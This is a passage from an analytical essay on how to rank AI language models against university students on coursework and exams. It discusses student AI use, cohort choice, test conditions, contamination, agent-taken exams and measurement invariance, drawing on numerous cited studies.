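where p is now the model's percentile if nobody in the class had used AI. When only weaker students use AI, q is 1, and the model in the example drops from the 80th percentile to the 60th. If everyone who would have beaten the model uses it, along with an equal number of others, q is 0.5 and the percentile stays at 80. In that case the good students have lowered their own marks to the model's level, which seems unlikely. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end of this range.

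AI-assisted work may also be better or worse than what the model produces alone. A student who checks the answers and repairs the faults can beat the model, while a student with an older or cheaper model may do worse. With p = 0.8 and f = 0.4, and AI users again spread evenly over the class, the results are far apart:

| AI-assisted work compared with the model's | Measured percentile |
|---|---|
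| Always better | 48 |
| Equal | 68 |
| Always worse | 88 |

The last row could realistically apply when a researcher tests a new and expensive model against students who used last year's free one. The model would then rank higher than it would against unaided students. The bias can go in either direction, so a rank in such a class is not a safe lower limit on the model's ability.

A researcher who knew f could reverse the first formula:

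p = (p′ − 0.5f)/(1 − f)

If the measured percentile is 68, the true percentile is 72.5 if f is 0.2, 80 if f is 0.4, and 95 if f is 0.6. Estimates of f are rarely good enough to tell which of these is right. Students have reasons not to confess, and the 53 who confessed at Brown did so only after Serrano had voided the midterm, which removed the risk of getting a zero for it. General surveys don't help much either. Gioino mentions that 57 percent of American college students report using AI in their coursework every week, but that figure includes students who ask for an explanation and then write their own answer.

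ChatGPT finished about one point below the class average on homework in AE 353 in the autumn of 2024, when students could have asked ChatGPT the same questions. The two scores would be close if the students and the model were about equally good at the homework, but also if many of the students had copied its answers.

### Older classes or supervised ones

One remedy is to compare the model with a class that finished before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The 71 students in the Codex study did, and they took their tests under supervision, so their marks are a very good record of unaided work. Students in older classes also did projects and wrote long essays without a chatbot.

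The drawback of an older class is that a newer model may have trained on its questions and solutions, because teachers and students put them online. This contamination would raise the model's mark, whereas AI use by students usually lowers the model's rank. Many classes in 2020 and 2021 took place online during the pandemic, so for most purposes a class from 2018 or 2019 is a better choice, if its marks and questions still exist and the course has not changed much.

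The other remedy is to give a current class new questions in a supervised room. The Korea Daily reports that Serrano now recommends at least one such exam in every course, as a baseline for judging the other marks. Supervision has become harder because students can buy glasses and calculators with cameras and built-in AI, but it still makes large-scale copying much less likely.

Students who take a supervised exam without AI may still have used it all term. Sylvia Kuo, who has taught economics at Brown for more than a decade, told The Brown Daily Herald that exam scores had fallen in the last year although the content was roughly the same. The Decoder describes a study of more than 26,000 school pupils in central China, whose homework scores rose by 18 percent in the six months after they started using AI while their exam scores fell by 20 percent. If university students are changing in the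 same way, a model can rank higher every year without improving.

However, an experiment reported by UMass Amherst found that AI use had no measurable effect on exam scores. One section of an economics course, with 29 students, could use AI with guidance, and another, with 28, could not. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation, which is enough to move a model from the 50th percentile to the 69th. The students also had to disclose their AI use, and guided use of this kind may do less harm than copying homework from an AI.

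A supervised exam also covers only part of what a course teaches, so a model's rank on exams can't substitute for its rank on projects. Chirikov warned Times Higher Education that moving all assessment back to exams would narrow what universities measure, because writing a research paper or building an app takes sustained work.

The better cohort therefore depends on the type of work. For exams, a supervised current class with new questions is usually better, because a leaked exam can completely spoil the result, while students' skills decline gradually, if at all. For projects and long essays, an older class is better, even though the model may have seen the assignments, because current students working at home may have had help from AI.

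Teachers who keep their exams private can compare a current class with earlier ones by reusing some old questions in the new exam. Suppose students in 2019 got 75 percent of these questions right and current students get 60 percent right. A model at the 70th percentile of the current class would probably have ranked lower in the 2019 class, and its answers to the old questions would help to show how much lower.

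## Whether the model and the students worked under the same conditions

A well-documented class is a fair standard only if the model took the exam under similar conditions (premise 5), and it rarely does. Students work in a room under a time limit with whatever notes the teacher allows, while a researcher pastes the same questions into a program, often months later. Some of these differences help the model and others help the students, so the rank could be biased in either direction.

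### Which side each difference favours

A closed-book exam favours the model on recall questions. Students have to learn definitions and formulas by heart, whereas a model retains much of what it was trained on. Suppose an exam gives 40 marks for recall and 60 for solving problems. A model scores 38 on recall and 36 on problems, for a total of 74, and a student scores 26 and 45, for a total of 71. If access to notes had raised the student's recall score to 37, the student would have ranked above the model, by 82 to 74.

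Time limits also favour the model, which can write in minutes what takes a student an hour. But many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a limit on its length is a better equivalent of an exam's time limit than minutes are. Researchers often set such a limit. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Classroom Final Exam*, set it at 16,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, point out that a model can solve a problem it had failed if it is allowed to reason for longer.

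Extra attempts favour whichever side gets them, but Codex and the students were both allowed up to ten per question. Feedback makes each attempt more useful because it shows whether the answer needs correcting. With feedback, even a rule that is the same for both sides can favour the model. If an exam allows unlimited checking for 45 minutes, a student may manage twenty checks and a program several hundred.

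Access to tools can favor either the model or the students. A model that has to do long arithmetic without a calculator is worse off than a student who has one, while a model with web access may find the solutions online. The lack of a tool can also make a test measure a different ability from the one intended. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles, in which one string of letters changes and the solver has to change another string in the same way. Models did well with the ordinary alphabet and worse with a scrambled one, which some researchers took as a sign that the models could not reason by analogy. Others replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did unreliably without a tool such as Python. People can count the positions by looking back at the scrambled alphabet on the page.

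Turning a diagram into words usually favours the model, because a description such as "a 2 kg block rests on a 30-degree slope" does part of the work that students must do themselves. A poor description can put the model at a disadvantage by leaving out something the students could see. Models have been weak at reading figures. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) notes many perception errors on college questions with images, most of which were abstract sketches. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on 433 questions in electrical and computer engineering. Some models seemed weak in electrical engineering, but the cause was the questions with figures, not the subject.

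Leaving out questions with diagrams favours the model even more. If a model answers six of seven text questions correctly and would have failed all three questions with diagrams, it scores 86 percent instead of 60. The researcher should at least recalculate the students' marks on the same seven questions. The comparison is then fair for those seven, but it no longer covers the whole exam.

A term of teaching gives the students an advantage. The model was trained on far more text about the subject than they have read, but it lacks the lecturer's instructions on which method to use and how much working to show. Researchers can partly make up for this by giving it the syllabus, the lecture notes and a few marked answers.

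Students can become tired or nervous during an exam, which favours the model. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that researchers can run an algorithm through many trials without worrying that it will tire. Students may also have slept badly, or may try less hard because they need only a pass. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving visual puzzles, warns that its average scores might have changed if the pay had been different or the time pressure greater. An exam that counts towards a degree probably motivates people better than a small payment, so in this respect a class is a better comparison group than the paid volunteers in many AI studies.

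### Performance and competence

These differences matter because a mark records what someone did on one occasion, while the claim "as capable as the k-th student" is about what someone can do. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies to this problem an old distinction from linguistics between competence, the knowledge a system has, and performance, what it does when asked to use that knowledge. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but slipped.

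Firestone, a psychologist, takes his best examples from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when psychologists showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects floating in the air than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. They seem to have known that things fall but lacked the motor control to show it. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. Researchers therefore raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence of a lack of linguistic competence than a failure to speak.

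Machines can also have limits that hide what they can do. One image-recognition program, which had to choose from a fixed list of labels, labelled a pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". The label looks like an absurd mistake to anyone who doesn't know about the list. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same picture and a few labels from the list, the participants tended to choose the program's label more often than they would by chance.

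Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, found a similar problem in a comparison of people and language models, which Millière and Rathkopf describe in detail. The task was to make verbs agree with distant subjects in nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old." An earlier study had found that people did better than language models. However, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences. Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts to match the people's practice. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

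In a class ranking, the students have had months of practice with the kind of answer the examiner wants. If a model does badly with bare questions, it may lack the ability or may simply not know what is expected. Good marks are open to doubt too. Millière and Rathkopf mention both the student who performs well without competence by cheating and the anxious student who knows the material but fails. They complain that researchers usually question whether a language model's successes reflect its competence, but not whether its failures do.

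The distinction could become an excuse, because one can always blame a failure on the conditions. One can check that explanation by changing the condition and testing again, as the researchers did with Nim. In the control systems course, ChatGPT barely improved when it received the midterm solutions, so the lack of those solutions doesn't explain its lost marks on the final.

### Identical conditions or the best conditions for each

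Researchers disagree about what a fair comparison requires. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes that people do the tasks under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. This rule is easy to check and leaves little room to favour either side.

Firestone accepts equal treatment in many cases, but argues that it is sometimes impossible or undesirable. Psychologists who study how different species learn from rewards give water to rodents, stickers to children and money to adults. Giving all of them money would be equal treatment, but it would ruin the experiment because rodents have no use for money. In such cases he recommends giving each side a different task chosen to test the same ability.

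Others want each side to have the conditions in which it does best. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a standard for reporting tests of whether AI systems could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Underestimating a model is dangerous in that field, so they put great weight on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and context that draw out a model's best performance. They ask for similar care with people, who may need more time, suitable tools and a financial incentive, because a poorly motivated group of experts makes the human baseline too low.

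*TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose machine learning experiments. Its 24 human experts had fixed limits on computing power and time, and the same AI program wrote everyone's code. But the researchers paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

The second approach has a practical flaw in a class ranking, because researchers can't go back and give the 71 students in the Codex study a quiet room, unlimited time and a cash prize. If a researcher then spends a week improving the model's prompts, only the model gets its best conditions, and its rank will overstate its ability relative to the students'. The opposite mistake is to compare the model with what a good student could do on an ideal day. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls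 this bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring a machine against an inflated idea of human competence. Using the students' real marks avoids that mistake.

The most sensible rule is to ask whether a condition is part of the ability the exam is meant to measure. A mental arithmetic test is meant to test calculation without a calculator, so the model shouldn't have one either. A control systems exam isn't meant to test long division, so if the students have calculators, the model should have one too. Teachers will disagree about some cases, such as whether an engineer's ability includes working fast. The rule doesn't apply when the claim is that a course is vulnerable to cheating, because then the model should have whatever a cheating student would have.

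### GPT-4 in fifty courses

The study *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* shows how much the choice of conditions can matter. It covers 5,579 questions, most of them multiple choice, from real exams, assignments and exercises in 50 courses at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. Its results are for GPT-4, the strongest public model when the researchers began in 2023, and are now out of date, but few later studies have varied the conditions across so many courses.

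The researchers asked GPT-4 every question in eight ways. It averaged 55.9 percent when they asked only for the answer and 65.1 percent when they asked it to reason before answering. In a class with an average of 65 and a standard deviation of 10, that difference would move a model from the 18th percentile to the 50th, or from about 59th to 36th of 71.

The researchers put each question to the model with eight different prompts and combined the answers in two ways. Choosing the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the subject, gave a score of 65.8 percent, hardly better than the single prompt that asked for reasoning. Counting a question as correct if any of the eight answers was correct gave 85.1 percent.

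The higher figure depends on a person who can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. It is therefore the score of a team with a perfect judge, not of GPT-4. Even random guessing does well by this measure. On a question with four options, the chance that at least one of eight guesses is right is

1 − (3/4)⁸ ≈ 0.90

GPT-4's answers were not random guesses, and many were the same, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Students, however, have to hand in one answer, so 85.1 percent can't be ranked among their marks. A user who knew enough to pick the right answer on half of the questions where the most common answer was wrong and another was right would score about 75 percent.

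With the most common answer, the share of courses that GPT-4 would pass on multiple-choice questions rises from 38 percent at a pass mark of 70 to 89 percent at a pass mark of 50. These are the figures for some of the degree programmes, with both types of question included:

| Share of courses passed (%) | Pass mark 50 | Pass mark 60 | Pass mark 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, first year | 80 | 60 | 40 |
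| Physics, bachelor's | 100 | 56 | 33 |
| Physics, online | 100 | 64 | 27 |
| Computer science, master's | 100 | 83 | 50 |

Physics looks more vulnerable than engineering at a pass mark of 50 and less vulnerable at 70. GPT-4's answers are the same at every pass mark, but many of its course averages were between 50 and 70, so a small change in the pass mark changed many results. The programmes also contain few courses. For example, the online physics figures are consistent with 11 courses, of which GPT-4 passed 11, then 7, then 3 as the pass mark rose.

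The researchers left out every question with a diagram, figure or graph, and about 57 percent of the material they had collected did not qualify for the final set. If all of that material had been questions, and GPT-4 had answered 40 percent of them correctly, its overall score would have been about 51 percent instead of 65.8. The researchers also left out projects and laboratory work. Some of the courses deduct marks from students for wrong answers, but GPT-4 lost none. Deducting a third of a mark for each wrong answer would lower its score from 65.8 percent to 54.4, unless it could tell which questions to leave blank.

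These choices mostly favoured GPT-4, but the prompts did not. The researchers used published prompting methods that they could apply to every question without further conversation. They acknowledge that a student working on one question could spend longer and guide the model towards a better answer.

### Newer models on exam questions

Models have improved greatly since then, and the wording of the prompt seems to matter less. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 each performed similarly whether or not the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The paper's explanation is that developers had already built such techniques into the models, but it did not test this.

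GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered about 79 to 80 percent of the questions on the Iranian doctoral entrance exams, including those with figures. *ScienceArena* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.45 out of 30 on the theory paper of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, slightly more than the best human contestant. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), models came close to full marks on the easy questions of a game theory assignment, and more capable models did better on the harder ones.

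Gao and colleagues reported much lower scores in February 2026 on 449 university homework and exam problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model they tested, solved 59.69 percent. This isn't an estimate of its score in an ordinary course, because experts had removed the simple problems and a model got no credit for a problem unless every value in its answer was right. It scored 66.04 percent when the researchers counted each correct value separately. It solved more of the text-only problems (64.92 percent) than of those with images (48.61 percent). But the two groups contained different problems, and the researchers had removed the image problems that a model could solve without looking at the image.

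Developers have since released stronger models than any of these. On an ordinary written exam, the best current models would probably come near the top of most classes, and the conditions would affect their exact rank more than whether they pass. On exams with many diagrams, how the model receives the diagrams may still change its rank considerably.

### Questions the model has seen before

High scores on published exams may reflect contamination, meaning that the model saw the questions in training. Bean and colleagues warn that reusing existing exams makes this more likely. Gao and colleagues took their problems from public course pages, and many instructors had used those problems repeatedly.

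A model that has read past exam papers has had a similar advantage to students who practised on them. The comparison becomes unfair when the model has seen the questions on the exam itself and the students have not. The mark may then reflect memory, even if the model could also have solved the problems.

The best test is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model does much worse on them than on the old ones, it may have memorised some of the old ones, or the new questions may be harder. Students who have seen neither set can help to separate these explanations:

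D = (M_old − M_new) − (S_old − S_new)

If the model's average score falls from 90 percent on the old questions to 70 percent on the new ones, and the students' average falls from 75 to 65, the new questions are probably harder. But the model's score still fell 10 points more than the students'. This could be because the model had memorised answers to the old questions, or because something in the new questions is harder for models than for people. The extra drop is therefore a warning of possible contamination, but it doesn't measure how much the model memorised.

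An easier option is to change the numbers in the old questions. A model that has memorised "the answer is 42" will then fail, while one that has learned how to solve the question should succeed. The new numbers must keep the arithmetic about as easy as before. Even then, a model that has memorised a worked solution can follow its steps with the new numbers.

Changes that go further can make the question harder in another way. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered questions from a graduate economics exam with and without an irrelevant detail. The detail lowered their accuracy, and models that reason by default lost as much as those with no reasoning mode. Accuracy could drop like this even if no model had seen the exam.

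To avoid testing a model on questions from its training data, evaluators can also use questions written after its training cutoff, the date at which those data end. *LiveK12Bench* (2026) divides school exam questions by date for this reason, and ScienceArena uses recent olympiads. A model's release date is a poor substitute for its cutoff. The 2025 physics olympiad took place months before Gemini 3.1 Pro was released, so we can't tell from the release date alone whether the training data included the exam. A new exam may also contain old questions, since teachers borrow from textbooks and each other. If the model has web access, it can find published solutions regardless of its cutoff.

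A single exam is often too short for any of these tests. Suppose a model gets 18 of 20 original questions right and 15 of 20 altered ones. If the two sets are treated as independent samples, the difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 12, so it could easily be due to chance.

### An exam taken with an agent

The comparison is harder to define when students may use AI in the exam. Anand, who teaches Tools in Data Science, sets an online exam that permits AI. In *If a bot passes your exam, what are you teaching?*, he writes that several students scored 10 out of 10 in 15 of the 45 minutes allowed. He had a coding agent solve one question, which took about six minutes and cost about 50 cents. At that speed, one agent would need about an hour for ten questions, but several agents can work on different questions at once.

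In June 2026 Anand tried a similar exam of ten questions in front of about a hundred students. *How Codex Took the Exam* describes two runs of the Codex agent, which by then could use a web browser. Anand started one run and a student named Jaideep started the other, each with a short instruction. Both runs used GPT-5.5 with the same reasoning setting. Anand's run scored 9 and Jaideep's scored 10. At the model's standard price, the runs would have cost $2.66 and $2.21.

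The exam page had a "Check" button that reported whether an answer was right. The agents made several mistakes, including a wrong formula and some hasty guesses, and used the page's feedback to correct them. A student who had to submit one answer per question without checking it would have faced a very different exam. The one mark that Anand's run lost was due to an invalid access code for an outside service that the question required, not to faulty reasoning.

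Suppose that in a class of 71, 30 students scored 10 and another 10 scored 9. Jaideep's run would be at the 79th percentile and Anand's at the 51st, and the difference would be due to an access code. It also isn't clear who earned either rank. Jaideep wrote the instruction, opened the browser and provided a valid code, and the agent solved the questions. If his classmates did the same, comparing the model with the students means comparing one agent's run with runs of similar agents.

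Anand concludes that he should assess other skills, such as turning a vague request into a clear specification, connecting the right tools and staying within a budget. He would also look at the record of what the student and agent did, not only the final answer. To isolate the students' contribution, a teacher could give everyone the same agent and compare their results with those of the agent working from a fixed instruction. Similarly, in TasteVal the same program writes everyone's code, and the person or system being tested chooses the experiments. Comparing students with the agent would have shown little in Anand's exam, because an agent with a two-line instruction could already get full marks.

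### What a study has to state

Readers can judge these matters only if a study reports them. The STREAM standard concerns weapons-related tests, but most of its reporting criteria for the model and the human participants also apply to a class ranking. For the model, McCaslin and colleagues want a study to report the exact version, the prompts, the tools, the limits on time and text, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. For the human participants, they want the number of people, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had, what resources they could use and what motivated them. The study should also disclose any important difference between the human test and the AI test.

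McCaslin and colleagues often draw on a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues, which offers a checklist for studies with human baselines. Among the problems they cite from it are samples too small to give a stable standard, tests that researchers shortened for people to save money, and claims that a model is "above human average" with no account of who the humans were. A class avoids the last problem only if the study describes it. For a class ranking, the two lists come to roughly this:

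| | The students | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Number, course, year, who dropped out | Exact version, date of the test, training cutoff |
| Preparation | Teaching, past papers, practice tests | Prompts, examples, course materials |
| Questions | Which ones counted | Which ones it received, and in what form |
| Time | Time allowed and usually taken | Limits on reasoning and running time |
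| Help | Notes, calculator, web, AI | Tools, web, corrections by a person |
| Attempts | Number, feedback, penalties | Number, feedback, how the final answer was chosen |
| Effort | How much the exam counted | Reasoning setting, any refusals to answer |

Many studies leave out even basic details of their test conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined thousands of papers that test language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. Only 18.4 percent of the full texts gave the date of the test. Of those that tested reasoning models, 21.2 percent reported whether reasoning was on or off. Developers' reports have gaps too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports with the STREAM reporting standard and found noticeable differences. Only about a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues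 reviewed have a human baseline whose conditions could be reported.

When a researcher can't match the conditions, the best substitute is to test the model under more than one set and publish every rank. STREAM asks for results under alternative conditions, or a statement that nobody tested any. A model might sit an exam once with the students' restrictions and once with a calculator, the lecture notes and a longer limit on its reasoning. The choice of conditions would hardly matter if it came 12th and then 9th of 71, but if it came 40th and then 5th, a report of either rank would need to state the conditions.

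## Whether a course test measures the same thing in a model as in a student

Suppose a model takes an exam under the same conditions as the students, and a fair marker gives it the same mark as the student who came 17th. The two may have earned that mark in quite different ways. Premise 6 is that the exam measures the same ability in both, so that equal marks mean equal ability.

Test designers have long faced this problem with people. If a mathematics exam consists of long word problems, students who are still learning English may score lower than native speakers who are no better at mathematics. The exam tests these students, unlike the native speakers, on English as well as mathematics.

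### When equal ability gives equal marks

Measurement invariance is the property that people of equal ability get the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. The usual formal definition comes from a 1993 paper by Meredith:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X is the score, ξ is the ability, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. The left side is the distribution for people in group g who have ability ξ, and the right side is the distribution for everyone with that ability. If the two are equal, knowing someone's group doesn't help us predict their score once we know their ability.

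The equation can hold even if groups differ in average ability, for example if language models score higher than students because they know more chemistry. It fails if a model and a student who are equally good at chemistry have different chances of answering the same question correctly.

Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers estimate it from right and wrong answers. Item response theory is the standard framework for this ("item" is the technical word for a test question). Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, is

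P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of success. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73 percent.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, used this formula to place 11 language models among American school students. They estimated each question's difficulty as b ≈ ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of students who answered it correctly, and then estimated θ from each model's answers. If students' abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a model with θ = 1 is at the 84th percentile. This is a more refined way to rank a model in a class, but it assumes measurement invariance because it uses the same question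 difficulties for models as for students.

### Two papers with the same total

The results in this example are invented to show what can go wrong. The exam has five easy questions (b = −1.5) and five hard ones (b = 1.5).

| | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Total | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Model | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 | 0 |

In the one-parameter model, the estimate of θ depends only on the total score, so the student and the language model both get 0. Someone with θ = 0 has an 82 percent chance of answering each easy question correctly and an 18 percent chance on each hard one. The student's result, four easy questions and one hard one right, is about what we would expect, and 17 percent of people with this ability would get it. Only about 1 in 49,000 would get the language model's result.

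The estimate also makes bad predictions. On a new exam, θ = 0 predicts about eight correct answers to ten easy questions and two to ten hard ones. If the model keeps to its pattern, it will get two of the easy questions right and eight of the hard ones. Its ability is better described by two estimates, about −2.9 for easy questions and 2.9 for hard ones, because their average of 0 doesn't fit its performance on either kind.

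Few students produce test papers like the model's, because students who can do the hard questions have usually learned to do the easy ones first. But total scores alone would not reveal such papers. In *Psychometric Alignment*, He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024) randomly shuffled each schoolchild's right and wrong answers among the multiple-choice mathematics questions they had answered. Each child's total stayed the same, but the question difficulties estimated from the shuffled answers had almost no correlation with the original estimates (0.07).

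One remedy is to estimate several abilities for each person or model. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) does this when comparing people with AI systems on question answering, because a single skill is too limiting to tell them apart. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that a single pair of ability and difficulty values is often not enough to explain the results. But if a model has several abilities, it has a rank in the class for each one, and a single rank such as "17th of 71" can at best summarize them.

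### The argument against human tests

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) call it an "ontological error" to treat a language model's score on a human test as a measurement of a human trait. They compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot is dead.

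Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A human test is an instrument that its designers calibrated on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. They chose the questions and the scoring according to how those people answered.
2. A language model doesn't belong to that population, so the calibration may not apply to it.
3. The trait itself may not apply to it either, because psychologists derived the trait from the behaviour of people, who have bodies and social lives.
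4. Comparing scores between people and models therefore requires evidence of measurement invariance.
5. Researchers seldom look for this evidence, and when Sühr and colleagues looked, they found that invariance failed.

They conclude that researchers should work out which traits actually distinguish language models from one another, and build tests for those.

Their worked evidence comes from a questionnaire on the Big Five, the five broad traits that many psychologists use to describe personality. One statement in it is "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to indicate open-mindedness. They use a simple model of the answer to each question:

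X = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the trait, α is a constant, ε is noise, and λ, the loading, measures how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Among 470 people the loading was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained about 36 percent of the variation in answers (0.60²). Sühr and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the whole questionnaire 100 times. The loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained about 6 percent of the variation, and the answer depended almost as much on neuroticism.

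They also respond to several objections, including that a language model obviously has no personality, so there is nothing to investigate. They reply that nobody can prove this, but researchers can check whether the five traits explain a model's answers as well as they explain people's.

Sühr and colleagues are unimpressed by another objection, that some models' average scores look very human, because average human scores are close to the middle of the scale and a very crude strategy also produces scores there. Some statements are reversed, so agreeing with them lowers the score. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets 4 on an ordinary statement and 2 on a reversed one, for an average of 3.

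The alternative view that Sühr and colleagues take most seriously is that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning. Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks rank systems reliably even when the scores are unstable. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, for example, the systems' scores changed but their ranking held. Sühr and colleagues agree, but point out that rankings are stable only among systems trained on the same data, so the order of students and a language model may change from one exam to the next.

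### From personality to coursework

Sühr and colleagues name university entrance tests and the bar exam among their targets, but they tested invariance only on personality. Their evidence may not carry over to a course test, for two reasons.

The experiment treats 100 runs of one model as 100 people. People differ because they have different temperaments and histories, whereas the runs differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the answers would probably not show the five traits either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, but treating it as an individual would require a representative sample of models, and nobody knows what such a sample would contain.

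Other studies of personality tests have mostly had similar results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises several in which models agreed with both a statement and its opposite, or gave nearly opposite profiles when researchers reworded the prompt. But in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), where models answered a Big Five questionnaire in the role of particular people, two of the four models reached configural invariance when given those people's demographic details. This is a weak form of invariance in which the same questions group together as they do for people.

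The other reason is that personality questions have no correct answers. Agreeing with "I am inventive" indicates open-mindedness only because people who agree with it tend to give certain other answers and behave in certain ways. If those connections are missing in a language model, its answer means very little. A problem in control systems has a correct answer, and solving it is an achievement even if it doesn't predict anything else the model does.

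The first, second and fourth steps of the argument apply to coursework, but the evidence for the fifth has to come from course tests. The third step seems weaker for coursework than for personality, because knowing how to balance a chemical equation doesn't obviously require a body or a social life.

### Chemistry questions that favour one side

Differential item functioning means that a question is harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability. Test designers normally use it to find questions that are unfair to, say, women or second-language speakers. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues used it to compare chatbots with students.

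Their main example is a chemistry test of 22 multiple-choice questions, which 931 high school students had taken. They gave it 20 times to each of six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For each question they fitted the equation

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

where P is the chance of a correct answer, R is the number of other questions that the person or chatbot got right, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, a student and a chatbot with the same R have the same chance. Otherwise the question favours one side, and β₃ allows the advantage to depend on R.

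This method flagged 10 of the 22 questions, four in the chatbots' favour and six in the students'. These averages, calculated from the success rates that Zeinfeld and colleagues report for each question, show how large the differences are:

| Questions | Students (%) | Chatbots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 71 | 76 |
| The 4 that favour chatbots | 46 | 89 |
| The 6 that favour students | 85 | 50 |
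| The other 12 | 73 | 85 |

In the first row, the chatbots score slightly above the student average, but an ordinary student with 76 percent would not be expected to do so much worse on the six questions that most students found easy. Across all 22 questions, the correlation between the students' success rates and the chatbots' is about −0.07, so a question's difficulty for students is almost no help in predicting its difficulty for chatbots.

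If a teacher replaced the six questions with six more of the kind that favours chatbots, the chatbots would rank far higher in the class. The choice of questions within one test can thus affect their rank as much as the choice of course components.

These figures pool old and new chatbots, whose scores were far apart, so a success rate of 50 percent may come from a newer chatbot that is usually right and an older one that is usually wrong. The method is also less reliable when it flags so many questions, because it matches students and chatbots by their results on the other questions, many of which also favour one group. The table is good evidence that the two groups differ, but weaker evidence about which questions they differ on.

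*Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) proposes using differences between how AI systems and students answer to detect students who use AI on multiple-choice tests. This could not work if AI systems answered just like students of the same ability.

### A relativity test and a translated word

In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) had the models write out their reasoning, so they can say more about why the models got particular questions wrong. The test had 21 multiple-choice questions about how motion looks from different moving viewpoints. It had never been online, so it is very unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Over several years, 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento had taken it and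 averaged 61.5 percent.

Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers asked three models each question 30 times. GPT-5.2 averaged 73.3 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 88.6 and Gemini 3 Flash 97.0. If the students' scores follow a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 21.3, GPT-5.2 would be at about the 71st percentile.

GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in 97 percent of runs on the first question, which 87 percent of the students got right. Tufino and colleagues attribute this to the translation. The students read the test in Italian, but the models read an English version that translated "solidale al corpo" (fixed to the body) as "comoving", a word with a special meaning in Einstein's relativity. When the researchers replaced it with "attached", GPT-5.2 was right 80 percent of the time. Both Gemini models were always right with either wording.

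This failure is therefore weak evidence about GPT-5.2's grasp of physics. A bad translation can mislead people too, and test developers often use differential item functioning to find such faults. Tufino and colleagues sensibly count only the results with the corrected wording.

The model's failure on the fourth question is harder to explain away. Roberto sits on a bridge while Alice passes on a boat, and a drone flies straight across the river. Is the drone faster or slower for Alice than for Roberto? It must be faster, because the drone's motion is at right angles to the boat's and the two speeds combine as √(v² + u²). About 84 percent of the students got this right. GPT-5.2 got it wrong in all 30 runs, each time answering that it is impossible to know without the actual speeds.

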